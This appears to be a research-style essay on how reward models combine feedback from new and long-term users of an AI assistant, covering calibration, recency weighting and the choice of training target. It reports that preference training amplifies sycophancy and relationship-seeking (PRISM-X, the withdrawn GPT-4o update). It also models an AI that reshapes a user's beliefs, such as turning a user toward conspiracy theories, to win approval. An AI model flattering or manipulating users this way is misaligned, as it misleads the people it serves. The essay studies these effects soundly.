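Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested what happens when a reward model learns from people who were answering different questions. They used a public dataset in which half of the comparisons record which response was more helpful and the other half which was less harmful. They then checked how often each reward model preferred a harmful response to a safe one on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving:

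| Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed with people about helpfulness |
|---|---:|---:|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model was a compromise that did worse at each task than the model trained for that task. Pooling ratings from new and long-term users could produce a similar compromise if "better" meant "more impressive" to new users and "more reliable" to long-term ones, though those meanings would probably conflict less often than helpfulness and harmlessness do on such prompts.

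The researchers could detect the mixture without knowing which question each rater had answered. They trained models that predict a range of values for each response and measured how much of the variation the responses explained. In one version, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two together. A developer could make the same calculation for new users, long-term users and the pool. If the share for the pool were well below the share for each group, the two groups would probably be judging by different standards.

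Later work has found that real reward models can depart even from the Borda count. They calculate every score with the same parameters, so raising one response's score also changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that a simple reward model of this kind can rank one response above another even when every rater prefers the other. The proof doesn't show how often this happens, but it means that a developer can't assume the trained model will reflect a preference that new and long-term users share.

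### How hard each group pulls

The loading λ does not cancel when a user chooses between two responses. It multiplies the difference in value within the difference between the user's two scores, so it has the same effect as choice consistency. Groups of equal size can therefore have unequal influence on the reward model if their loadings differ.

Suppose half of the choices come from new users, who pick warm responses 60% of the time, and half from long-term users, who pick them 40% of the time. The pooled choices are then evenly split between warm and plain responses. If long-term users become three times as consistent without changing their priorities, they pick warm responses only 23% of the time, and the warm share of the pool falls to 41%. The reward model now favours plain responses because long-term users choose more consistently. Even if they never chose a warm response, the warm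 share would not fall below 30%.

Because of this limit, a strong preference can lose to a weak one. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example with two kinds of user. Applied to tenure, the example might have 70% new users, who value a warm response 1 unit more than a plain one, and 30% long-term users, who value it 3 units less. On average, users value the warm response 0.2 units less. But new users choose it 73% of the time and long-term users 5%, so the warm response wins 53% of all choices and gets the higher reward.

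Aouad and colleagues conclude that standard training amplifies the influence of uncertain users. In their example, it still counts each long-term user as nearly a full vote for the plain response, but doesn't capture how much further that user's preference goes. Their other conclusion, that in the limit training ignores the users with the strongest preferences, is therefore too strong.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how bad the result could be by comparing the average value that users get from a trained system with the highest average it could have given them. Suppose people's values for responses run from 0 to 1, and they choose a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 more than 99% of the time. If each user makes one comparison, then for any training method there is some population in which users get at most about 40% of that highest average. This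 is a worst case, and an ordinary mix of new and long-term users should do much better.

These results also depend on Gölz and colleagues' assumption that everyone chooses with the same consistency, even though their values differ. If long-term users choose more consistently only because they have had more practice, their values are not more extreme than new users' values, and it may be right for the pool to limit their influence. Choices alone can't distinguish greater consistency from more extreme values, because they identify only the product of consistency and preference weights. A developer who wants to maximise average value therefore needs evidence that a unit of preference means the same thing in both groups.

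### Counting people or counting ratings

A reward model can favour either group even if everyone's ratings mean exactly the same thing. Suppose new users are 70% of the people but give 30% of the ratings. They choose warm responses over plain ones 60% of the time, and long-term users do so 40% of the time. If every person counts equally, warm responses win:

$$0.7 \times 60\% + 0.3 \times 40\% = 54\%$$

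If every rating counts equally, they lose:

$$0.3 \times 60\% + 0.7 \times 40\% = 46\%$$

In this example, each long-term user gives more than five times as many ratings as each new user. Standard training gives every rating equal weight, so it would favour plain responses.

One percentage describes the average user and the other the average rating. Neither is a measurement error, and an invariance test can't show which one to use. The groups really disagree here, and the result depends on how much weight each group gets. In the thumbs data, by contrast, both groups preferred plain responses, and pooling the ratings reversed the order because the groups had rated different responses. Weighting each person equally would not have corrected that reversal, because new users would still have supplied most of the ratings of warm responses.

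The choice of weights matters even more when developers reduce several people's answers about a pair to the majority's choice before training, as Halpern and colleagues note many prominent systems do. The reward model would then learn that warm responses always win if the developer counted people, and that they always lose if it counted ratings.

The mix of new and long-term users can also change as a product ages. If new users give 70% of the ratings at launch and 30% two years later, support for warm responses falls from 54% to 46%. A reward model retrained on the later data would reverse its ranking, and the developer might think that users had changed their minds.

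### How training magnifies a small difference

Training the assistant to earn a higher reward can turn a slight preference into a nearly fixed habit. In the idealised version of the usual method, training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward *r*:

$$\text{new probability} \propto \text{old probability} \times e^{\eta r}$$

Here η is the strength of optimisation. Suppose the assistant initially writes warm and plain responses equally often. If warm responses win 54% of choices, their reward is 0.16 higher. After training with η = 1, the assistant writes warm responses 54% of the time, but with η = 10 it does so 83% of the time. If warm responses win only 46% of choices, training with η = 10 reduces them to 17%. At that strength, the decision to count people or ratings determines whether the assistant's responses are mostly warm or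 mostly plain.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied this process for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, public reward models gave the agreeing responses higher scores on average. They then had a chatbot write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Generating more responses made the chosen one more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less likely on the others.

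Shapira and colleagues trace such a tilt to the people who give feedback. They also conjecture that it is stronger when the rater wrote the prompt, because someone who holds a mistaken belief may prefer the answer that confirms it. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a chat product nearly always come from the person who wrote the prompt. The conjecture is untested. The tilt could also change with experience, weakening if users learn to distrust flattery or strengthening if they come to expect it.

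PRISM-X provides evidence from real users. Kirk and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the ratings that PRISM participants gave in 2023. Their method doesn't use a separate reward model, but it makes the same Bradley–Terry assumption. One version learned from everyone's pooled ratings, and another also learned a short code for each person. Participants who returned in 2025 talked to both versions and to the original model without knowing which was which.

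A language model then graded the conversations on scales from 1 to 10. Fine-tuning had raised sycophancy by 0.50 points and relationship-seeking by 0.63, and had made responses longer and more specific. All of these changes predicted higher ratings. With length and the other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy predicted a rating 2.25 points higher on the 100-point scale, and each extra point of relationship-seeking predicted a rating 1.11 points higher.

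If these associations were causal, the increase in sycophancy would add about 1.1 points to the average rating and the increase in relationship-seeking about 0.7. People rated the pooled version 4.3 points higher than the original and the personalised version 5.8 points higher, so the two traits would explain a good part of the improvement but less than half. Greater specificity would add 2.2 points, more than the two traits combined.

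Participants gave these ratings after a few minutes with each model. The appeal of relationship-seeking models had declined in the month-long trial, so part of what PRISM-X participants rewarded may not last. But the PRISM-X participants had become much heavier users of AI since 2023 and still rewarded these traits, so general experience with AI had not removed the preference. Comparing participants who had become daily users with those who had not would be a better test, and Kirk and colleagues have released the data needed to do this.

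### Thumbs in the GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-known case in which user feedback may have helped make a model worse. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside other changes, including to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI judged that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the problem because it can favour agreeable responses.

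Trials before launch didn't reveal the problem, as the small number of users who took part seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". It finished releasing the update on a Friday and began a full rollback the following Monday.

The episode shows that adding thumbs data to training can be risky, but it provides little evidence about whether ratings change with length of use. Neither of OpenAI's two accounts compares thumbs ratings from new and long-term users or reports how long people in the trials had been using ChatGPT. In the first account, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which fits the idea that people tire of flattery. But sycophancy would also have increased if new and long-term users had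 liked agreeable responses equally and gone on liking them. The tilt that Shapira and colleagues describe can occur without any difference between users.

OpenAI could investigate this with data it probably has. It could train one reward model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users in their first month and another on ratings from people who had used ChatGPT for at least a year, then use both to score responses from the withdrawn model and its predecessor to the same prompts. If only the first-month reward model gave the withdrawn model higher scores, newcomers' feedback would be a likely part of the cause. If both did, the problem would lie in what users reward regardless of how long they have used ChatGPT.

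### Whether the differences average out

Developers might reasonably object that these differences should cancel out, because they collect feedback from millions of people, some strict and some lenient, some fond of warmth and some impatient with it.

Some differences between raters cancel out, such as strictness, which has no effect when one person chooses between responses, even in a small sample. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a pooled reward model ranks responses by their average value if people's departures from that average are random and follow the same pattern for every response. Idiosyncratic tastes and passing moods may come close to meeting these conditions. A change in priorities as people use the system longer does not, because it moves many people in the same direction on the same kinds of response. Some rating errors are also systematic, which is why 18.6% of majority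 harm labels reversed when Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent raters.

PRISM-X offers the best practical evidence for the objection. The model trained on pooled ratings improved three quarters as much as the personalised one, and the difference was only 1.5 points out of 100. Most of what the participants wanted was apparently shared, or at least predictable from their prompts. However, the personalised model had only about 46 ratings per person, so it may have missed real differences. The comparison also can't detect an error that everyone shares, since both models would learn it.

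Collecting choices from more users would not always help. In the adapted example from Aouad and colleagues, 53% of choices favoured the warm response even though people valued it less on average than the plain one. The warm response would also get 53% if everyone valued it slightly more than the plain one, by 0.1 units. With one choice per person, the two populations produce identical data however many people take part, so no training method could reveal that the first population would be better off with the plain response.

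Repeated choices from the same person can distinguish strong preferences from weak ones. Someone who picks the warm response nine times out of ten has a stronger preference than someone who picks it six times out of ten. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, calculated how many times each person must compare two systems on the same task before a developer can rank the systems by average value. Halving the difference in value that the developer wants to detect can quadruple the number of repetitions with a simple method, but adds only a roughly fixed number with the best methods.

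Existing datasets lack the repeated comparisons this calculation needs. Aiyer and Shao point out that Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in its January 2024 data, an average of fewer than three each, and those votes were not repeats of one comparison. Their calculation also assumes that each repeated answer is independent, but people who remember their previous choice will tend to repeat it, which would make a mild preference look strong. Like Gölz and colleagues, Aiyer and Shao assume that everyone is equally consistent.

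A developer can test the objection on its own feedback. It could train separate reward models on new and long-term users' choices between the same saved responses, and count how often the two models rank the responses differently. It would then do the same with two random groups of the same sizes, whose models will also differ somewhat because of noise. If splitting users by tenure produces no more disagreement than splitting them at random, pooling their choices is probably safe for those kinds of response. If it produces much more, collecting more of the same feedback will only reinforce a ranking that depends on which users supplied it.

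## Correcting the ratings and deciding whose count

A developer that finds a difference between new and long-term users' ratings can correct the scores, model the two groups separately or stop combining them. The remedy depends on what differs, and the developer should check in this order:

1. If the groups mean different things by a question, ask separate questions and don't pool the old answers.
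2. If they mean the same thing but give different weight to qualities such as warmth and accuracy, predict each group's judgement separately and choose openly how to combine the predictions.
3. If they differ only in how they use the scale, calibrate the scores.
4. If none of these differences is large enough to matter, pool the ratings. The developer still has to decide whether every person or every rating counts equally.

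Calibration comes late because it only stretches or shifts a person's scores, which can't turn a rating of how impressive a response was into a rating of how reliable it was. If interviews show that newcomers call a response "good" when it impresses them and long-term users call it "good" when they could rely on it, the developer should ask everyone both "Did this impress you?" and "Would you act on this without checking it?" It can then test the new questions for invariance and train a separate reward model on each. If only one of several questions works differently for the two groups, partial invariance is enough.

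Sometimes the evidence can't show whether long-term users have become stricter or less satisfied. The developer can still learn which responses these users prefer from the choices each person makes between two responses, since neither change would affect those choices. The developer should treat their overall satisfaction as unknown.

### Calibrating each person's scores

Calibration estimates how a person uses the scale and allows for it. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, gives each rater a slope and an offset:

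score = slope × reward + offset + error

The reward is the score a shared reward model assigns to the response. It stands in for the latent variable, so the slope corresponds to a loading and the offset to an intercept.

A person who has given only a few ratings may look strict by chance. Raj therefore moves each person's estimate towards the average for all raters, a step called shrinkage. The weight on the person's own estimate is

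$$w = \frac{B}{B+V}$$

where *B* is how much the true offsets vary between people and *V* is the variance of the error in this person's estimate. The average gets the remaining weight, 1 − *w*.

In PRISM, *B* is about 116 and the error in individual ratings has a standard deviation of 23.5 points. Suppose Ana has given five ratings that average 12 points below the model's prediction for a typical user. Then *V* is 23.5²/5, or about 110, and *w* is 116/(116 + 110) = 0.51. Her estimated offset is 6 points below average instead of 12. If she had given 20 ratings with the same average, *w* would be 0.81 and her estimated offset would be almost 10 points below average.

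Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM participants. Using a separate slope and offset for each person, instead of the same ones for everyone, reduced the typical error in predicting a rating from 25.5 points to 23.3, or by 8.58%. The reduction was 7.55% when the method predicted each person's later ratings from their earlier ones, and 5.88% when it predicted the ratings in a conversation it had not been fitted to.

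Most of the improvement comes from knowing who rates generously. Adjusting the offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46%, and this gain appeared even when Raj scrambled the reward scores. Predictions got worse for 28% of people. With about three ratings per person, the method did worse than using a single line for everyone. It became reliably better only with five or more ratings per person, and many newcomers will not have given that many.

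Calibration left the reward model's accuracy in predicting choices unchanged at 68.34%, because multiplying two responses' scores by the same positive slope and adding the same offset doesn't change which one scores higher. PEBS therefore can't help a developer find the response that a particular person prefers.

It also cannot repair a ranking that pooled thumbs ratings have reversed, because it works on the scores of a reward model that has already learned from those ratings. The developer has to allow for leniency during training. In the earlier example, adding a term for tenure group to the yes/no reward model would have made it compare warm and plain responses within each group, and the plain ones would have scored higher because both groups preferred them.

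In some tests, the method also increased the error, by 171% with a reward model built on Llama-3-8B and by 110% with one built on Yi-1.5-34B. But the "raters" in those tests were five qualities of a response, such as coherence and verbosity, not people. On PRISM and on the PluriHarms harm ratings, the error fell with all three reward models that Raj tried. A developer should test the method on its own reward model, but the failures are weak evidence about whether people's ratings can be calibrated.

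### Letting the correction change with tenure

PEBS gives each person one slope and one offset for good. To allow for tenure *t*, a developer could let both change:

$$\text{score} = [\text{slope} + a f(t)] \times \text{reward} + [\text{offset} + b f(t)] + \text{error}$$

Here *a* and *b* are the average changes with tenure, and *f* is the shape of the change. The developer would then no longer use how Ana used the scale in week one to correct her month-twelve ratings.

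This also changes the average that the method shrinks each estimate towards. Suppose newcomers' true offsets are 6 points above the overall average and long-term users' are 6 points below it. Newcomers have given five ratings each and long-term users 100. If the method shrinks everyone's estimate towards the overall average, the estimates will average 3.1 points above it for newcomers and 5.7 below it for long-term users. The estimated gap is then 8.8 points instead of 12, mainly because the method understates how generous newcomers are. Shrinking each person's estimate towards the average for their tenure avoids this.

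Tenure may explain little of the variation in people's slopes and offsets. Raj checked whether age, gender, region, education, politics or fluency in English predicted them. Only gender was clearly related to the offsets, and it accounted for less than 2% of their variation. A developer can run the same check on tenure. Researchers could also test directly whether offsets are stable by checking how well the 2023 offsets of the 530 people who returned for PRISM-X predict their 2025 ratings.

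The bigger danger is correcting too much. Like the Rasch model, the equation assumes that a response is worth the same to everyone. If long-term users value every response 10 points less, their estimated offset falls by 10 points and calibration adds the 10 points back. Ana's ratings of 80 and 70 both become 80, so the developer's charts would show steady satisfaction while she was thinking of cancelling her subscription.

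When long-term users' ratings fall, a developer should correct only as much of the fall as an anchor supports. Suppose these users rate the anchor, a set of saved responses, 4 points lower than they used to, and the developer has good evidence that those responses are worth as much to them as before. If their other ratings have fallen by 10 points, the developer should add 4 points back to those ratings and leave the other 6 uncorrected.

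Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, ask whether the ability to "correct" feedback could be abused to remove inconvenient views. The worry applies here because a company would rather learn that its users have become hard to please than that its product has become less useful. Keeping the uncorrected ratings next to the corrected ones lets others see what the company changed.

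### Keeping the groups apart

When raters' priorities differ, a reward model trained on everyone's ratings combines those priorities in a way that nobody chose. Conitzer and colleagues propose two separate steps. First, a model predicts how a person would rate a response based on that person's features, which can include tenure. Then an explicit rule combines the predictions across a sample of people who represent everyone with a stake in the system.

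Suppose the model predicts these ratings for two responses to the same prompt:

| | Warm response | Accurate response |
|---|---:|---:|
| New users | 80 | 72 |
| Long-term users | 60 | 74 |
| Average if 70% are new | 74 | 72.6 |
| Average if the groups count equally | 70 | 73 |
| Rating from the less satisfied group | 60 | 72 |

The warm response wins if the developer weights the groups by their share of users. The accurate one wins if the developer counts the groups equally or picks the response whose lowest group rating is highest. Each rule can be reasonably defended, and the developer has to pick one and say why.

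The averages also depend on measurement invariance. If long-term users grade 10 points more strictly, their 60 and 74 correspond to 70 and 84 on the newcomers' scale. Weighting by share of users gives 77 for the warm response and 75.6 for the accurate one, so the warm response still ranks first. But under the rule that protects the less satisfied group, the two are now nearly tied, with 70 for the warm response and 72 for the accurate one. Combining rankings needs no common scale, because it uses only the order in which each person puts the responses. However, it counts a slight preference as much as a strong one.

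A reward model may not make good use of extra information about the user. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that simply adding a user's history to the input made reward models less accurate, and that they needed further training to benefit from it. A developer that adds "has used the assistant for 14 months" to the input should shuffle those labels between users and check whether predictions get worse, because if they don't, the model is ignoring how long people have used the assistant.

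Tenure may also be the wrong way to divide users. *P-GenRM* (2026) groups users by clustering their inferred preferences. In Raj's comparison on unseen PRISM conversations, P-GenRM reduced prediction error by 8.13%, compared with 5.88% for PEBS. If clusters like these predict ratings much better than tenure does, a developer that splits users by tenure is separating the wrong groups.

Events in people's lives also change their preferences, however long they have used the system. In *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), 160 people rated six preferences related to something they planned to do, then rated them again about two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events that went ahead, between two and five of the six preferences had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. This figure has no comparison with weeks when nothing happened, so it probably includes some preferences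 that would have moved anyway.

Li and colleagues also built simulated histories in which a life event changes what a user wants, and tested whether language models could detect the change. When they made mistakes, all 25 models tended to favour the outdated preference. For two of the newest models, adding one sentence that stated the change raised accuracy by 11 to 22 percentage points. Asking long-term users now and then what they want may therefore work better than inferring it from how long ago they joined.

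Another approach is to infer a person's priorities from their latest choices. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) found that pairwise choices alone were not enough to do this and added response times. Quick choices often indicate strong preferences, so response time could help separate strength of preference from choice consistency. But long-term users may also choose quickly because they know the interface. Broukhim and colleagues' raters sped up within a single sitting, so response time would need its own invariance test.

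### Recent ratings and experienced raters

Several training methods give more weight to recent feedback, and it is easy to mistake this for giving more weight to experienced users. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapted direct preference optimisation, which trains a chat model on people's choices without a separate reward model. They multiply the penalty for each choice by

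$$\gamma^{\,T-t-1}$$

where *T* is the present, *t* is when the person made the choice, and γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.95, a choice made 14 steps before the newest one counts about half as much.

Son and colleagues tested this on simulated changes, for example by labelling older pairs with one reward model and newer pairs with another. When most of the labels had changed and the change was recent, their method predicted the new preferences up to 20 percentage points more accurately than the standard one. It did as well as the standard method when nothing had changed. Adding the time step to the prompt made no meaningful difference.

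In their formula, *t* is a calendar date. Suppose the weight halves every year and today is January 2027:

| Rater | Joined | Rated | Tenure at rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Ana | January 2024 | January 2026 | 2 years | 0.5 |
| Ben | January 2027 | January 2027 | None | 1 |

If last year's ratings count half as much as this year's, a rating Ben gave this year on his first day counts twice as much as one Ana gave last year after two years of use. If they had rated on the same day, their ratings would have counted equally. In a fast-growing product, recent ratings come mostly from newcomers, so discounting by date gives more weight to the least experienced users. For example, if newcomers gave 30% of last year's ratings and 70% of an equal number this year, they gave half of all the ratings but have 57% of the weight.

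Date and tenure increase together only within one person's ratings. *WASP* (2026) gives some evidence that recency matters for a single person. The study gave a language model part of a user's history and measured how well the model predicted text the user wrote later. In one of two datasets, a user's oldest history improved predictions over a stranger's history by about half as much as their newest history did. In the other, it improved them by only 7% as much. The difference between old and new history may reflect changes in what people wrote about as well as in what they liked.

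Discounting all ratings by age also discards evidence of preferences that have not changed. Someone who starts to want longer answers probably still wants them to be correct. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) addresses this with a small model that picks which of several chatbots' responses to show a user. The model keeps an uncertainty estimate for each kind of response. When a rating differs from the model's prediction by more than is usual for that user, the model raises its uncertainty for that kind of response only, and is more likely to show such responses until its predictions improve.

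On PRISM data with simulated changes in preference, PEARL earned ratings 3 to 10 points higher out of 100 than methods that forget everything at the same rate. PEARL suits differences in tenure better than discounting by date does, because errors in predicting each user's ratings trigger the forgetting. It would still treat a user who had only become stricter as one whose preferences had changed, at least until it learned to predict the lower ratings.

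### Waiting for a better-informed rating

Delaying a rating gives people time to find out whether the response was good. Suppose newcomers rate a confident legal answer 85, and long-term users, who have learned to distrust such answers, rate it 75. After checking it, both groups rate it 70. The developer could then use the delayed ratings without deciding whose first impression to trust.

Few people will rate anything twice, so the developer could ask a random sample of each group for a second rating and train a model to predict it from the first rating and the response. Gebreegziabher and colleagues, who collected both kinds of rating, deliberately treat neither as correct. A later rating is better evidence if the person has learned something about the response in between, but not if they have only forgotten why they liked it.

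Pinterest already trains its recommendations on what users do later. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes rewards based on later activity and penalties for signs of a poor experience, such as opening an image and leaving it quickly. The cutoff for "quickly" depends on the user's state, so the same behaviour can be treated as a poor experience for one user but not for another. This worked better than using one cutoff for everyone.

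### When the system has changed the user

All of these methods need a target, which is hardest to choose when using the system has changed people's judgement. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this case in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using a model in which a person's way of judging is part of the situation that the AI can affect.

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He initially hates them and would score each one −100, but seeing one turns him into a believer who scores each one +100. Suppose the AI shows him one at each of ten steps. If Bob's judgement at each moment counts, the total is −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. If only his final judgement counts, the total is 1,000, because the believer approves even of the first one. If only his initial judgement counts, the total is −1,000, so the AI does nothing, which scores 0.

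Relying on the initial judgement seems right here only because of where Bob's story starts. If Bob had started as a believer, the same rule would have the AI keep him a believer, even if he later began to doubt. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can describe influence that most people would welcome. A student may hate practising an instrument and later be glad that a teacher insisted. The ratings alone can't distinguish Bob's case from the student's.

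Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible targets and find a serious weakness in each:

| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | Rewards making users easier to please |
| The user's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| The user's at the start | Holds users to preferences they may have outgrown |
| The one they would have developed without the AI | Gives no credit for helping people to judge better |
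| The user's at each moment, with no influence allowed | May rule out almost any useful action |
| The user's at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Makes the system less capable and still allows clickbait |
| One that the developer considers correct | Somebody has to decide which one is correct |
| Every judgement the user could come to hold, each of which must find the AI at least as good as doing nothing | May permit only doing nothing |

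Standard training on human feedback resembles the second target, because people judge a response after it has affected them. Son and colleagues place their own method between the third and seventh targets. Their method treats present preferences as the right ones, then gives future users a model that reflects those preferences.

A developer can roughly estimate the fourth target by randomly giving some users a plain version of the assistant for six months and others a warm one. The difference in what the two groups want at the end is the effect of warmth, and it shows how much of long-term users' fondness for warm responses the product itself produced. The plain version also influences people, so the experiment has no uninfluenced group for comparison.

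### Early or late judgement

Experienced users have seen more of the system's mistakes, compared more responses and found out which advice worked. This is a strong reason to trust them on questions of fact. Conitzer and colleagues note that elections give every voter the same weight, but that a developer might reasonably give experienced evaluators more weight.

But experience can make people's judgements simpler without making them better. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked people to choose which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answer to a repeated case 6–20% of the time, depending on the case. About half of them relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, which would be a reason to train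 on their later choices, or they may have been tired, which would be a reason to train on their earlier ones.

Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers need to know why people's preferences changed before choosing a method. Giving more weight to recent choices works when people have reconsidered their views, while methods that tolerate noise are better suited to inattention. Choices alone rarely show which has happened, so the researchers recommend asking people for their reasons. Their study lasted up to two weeks, and both kinds of change could be much larger over a year of using an AI assistant.

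Habit and dependence are also reasons to be cautious about long-term users' ratings. In the month-long trial of warm and cool models, people grew sadder about stopping but felt less understood. Someone who relies on an assistant for company may rate it highly because they would miss it, and a developer that trains on such ratings strengthens the attachment.

Survivorship bias makes the problem worse, because only people who stay become long-term users. Suppose 50 of 100 newcomers prefer warm responses and 50 prefer plain ones, and the assistant is warm. If 40 of those who prefer warm responses and 20 of those who prefer plain ones stay for a year, two-thirds of long-term users will prefer warm responses, though nobody has changed their mind. A developer that gives extra weight to long-term users' ratings will make the assistant even warmer and lose more of the people who prefer plain responses.

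The case for favouring long-term users' ratings is strongest if newcomers would make the same choices once they knew what long-term users know. The developer can test this by showing newcomers saved responses with the errors marked. If newcomers then choose as long-term users do, training on long-term users' choices gives newcomers what they would want if they were better informed. If newcomers still prefer the warm response after seeing its errors, the disagreement is about taste, and experience gives long-term users no special authority over what newcomers should like.

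The developer could run a similar test in the other direction by paying long-term users to take a month away from the assistant, then asking them how they want it to behave. Preferences that fade during the break are weaker grounds for training than those that survive it. People who left by choice should also have a say. Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing from the methods used to choose citizens' assemblies, which would let a developer reserve places on a panel for newcomers, long-term users and former users.

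When new and long-term users disagree about taste, the developer can also avoid choosing between them. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a group that splits up to go to different restaurants. An assistant could let people choose a warm or plain style, which respects both groups and takes little effort. Switching styles automatically the longer someone uses the assistant would be riskier, because a model that becomes warmer every month could create the preference for warmth it was meant to satisfy.

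### What the developer should publish

Outsiders can't judge these choices from a statement that a model "learns from user feedback". They would need:

- the share of users and of ratings that came from each range of tenure, and the weight each range had in training;
- the results of the invariance tests, the anchors behind them, and the range of conclusions that other plausible anchors would give;
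- the average correction that calibration made for each group, with the uncorrected ratings alongside;
- how many former users the developer asked, how many replied, and how their judgements differed;
- which judgement served as the target (early, late, delayed or a combination), who chose it and why;
- any randomised evidence about how the system changes what its users want.

The most useful single figure would be how often the weighting of new and long-term users' ratings changes which response is picked. A developer could take 1,000 prompts, pick the best response to each under two or three defensible weightings, and publish how many picks differ. If 20 differ, most users have little reason to care whose ratings counted. But if 300 do, the weighting is a major decision about how the assistant behaves, and the developer should publish examples of responses that were chosen or rejected because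 of it.
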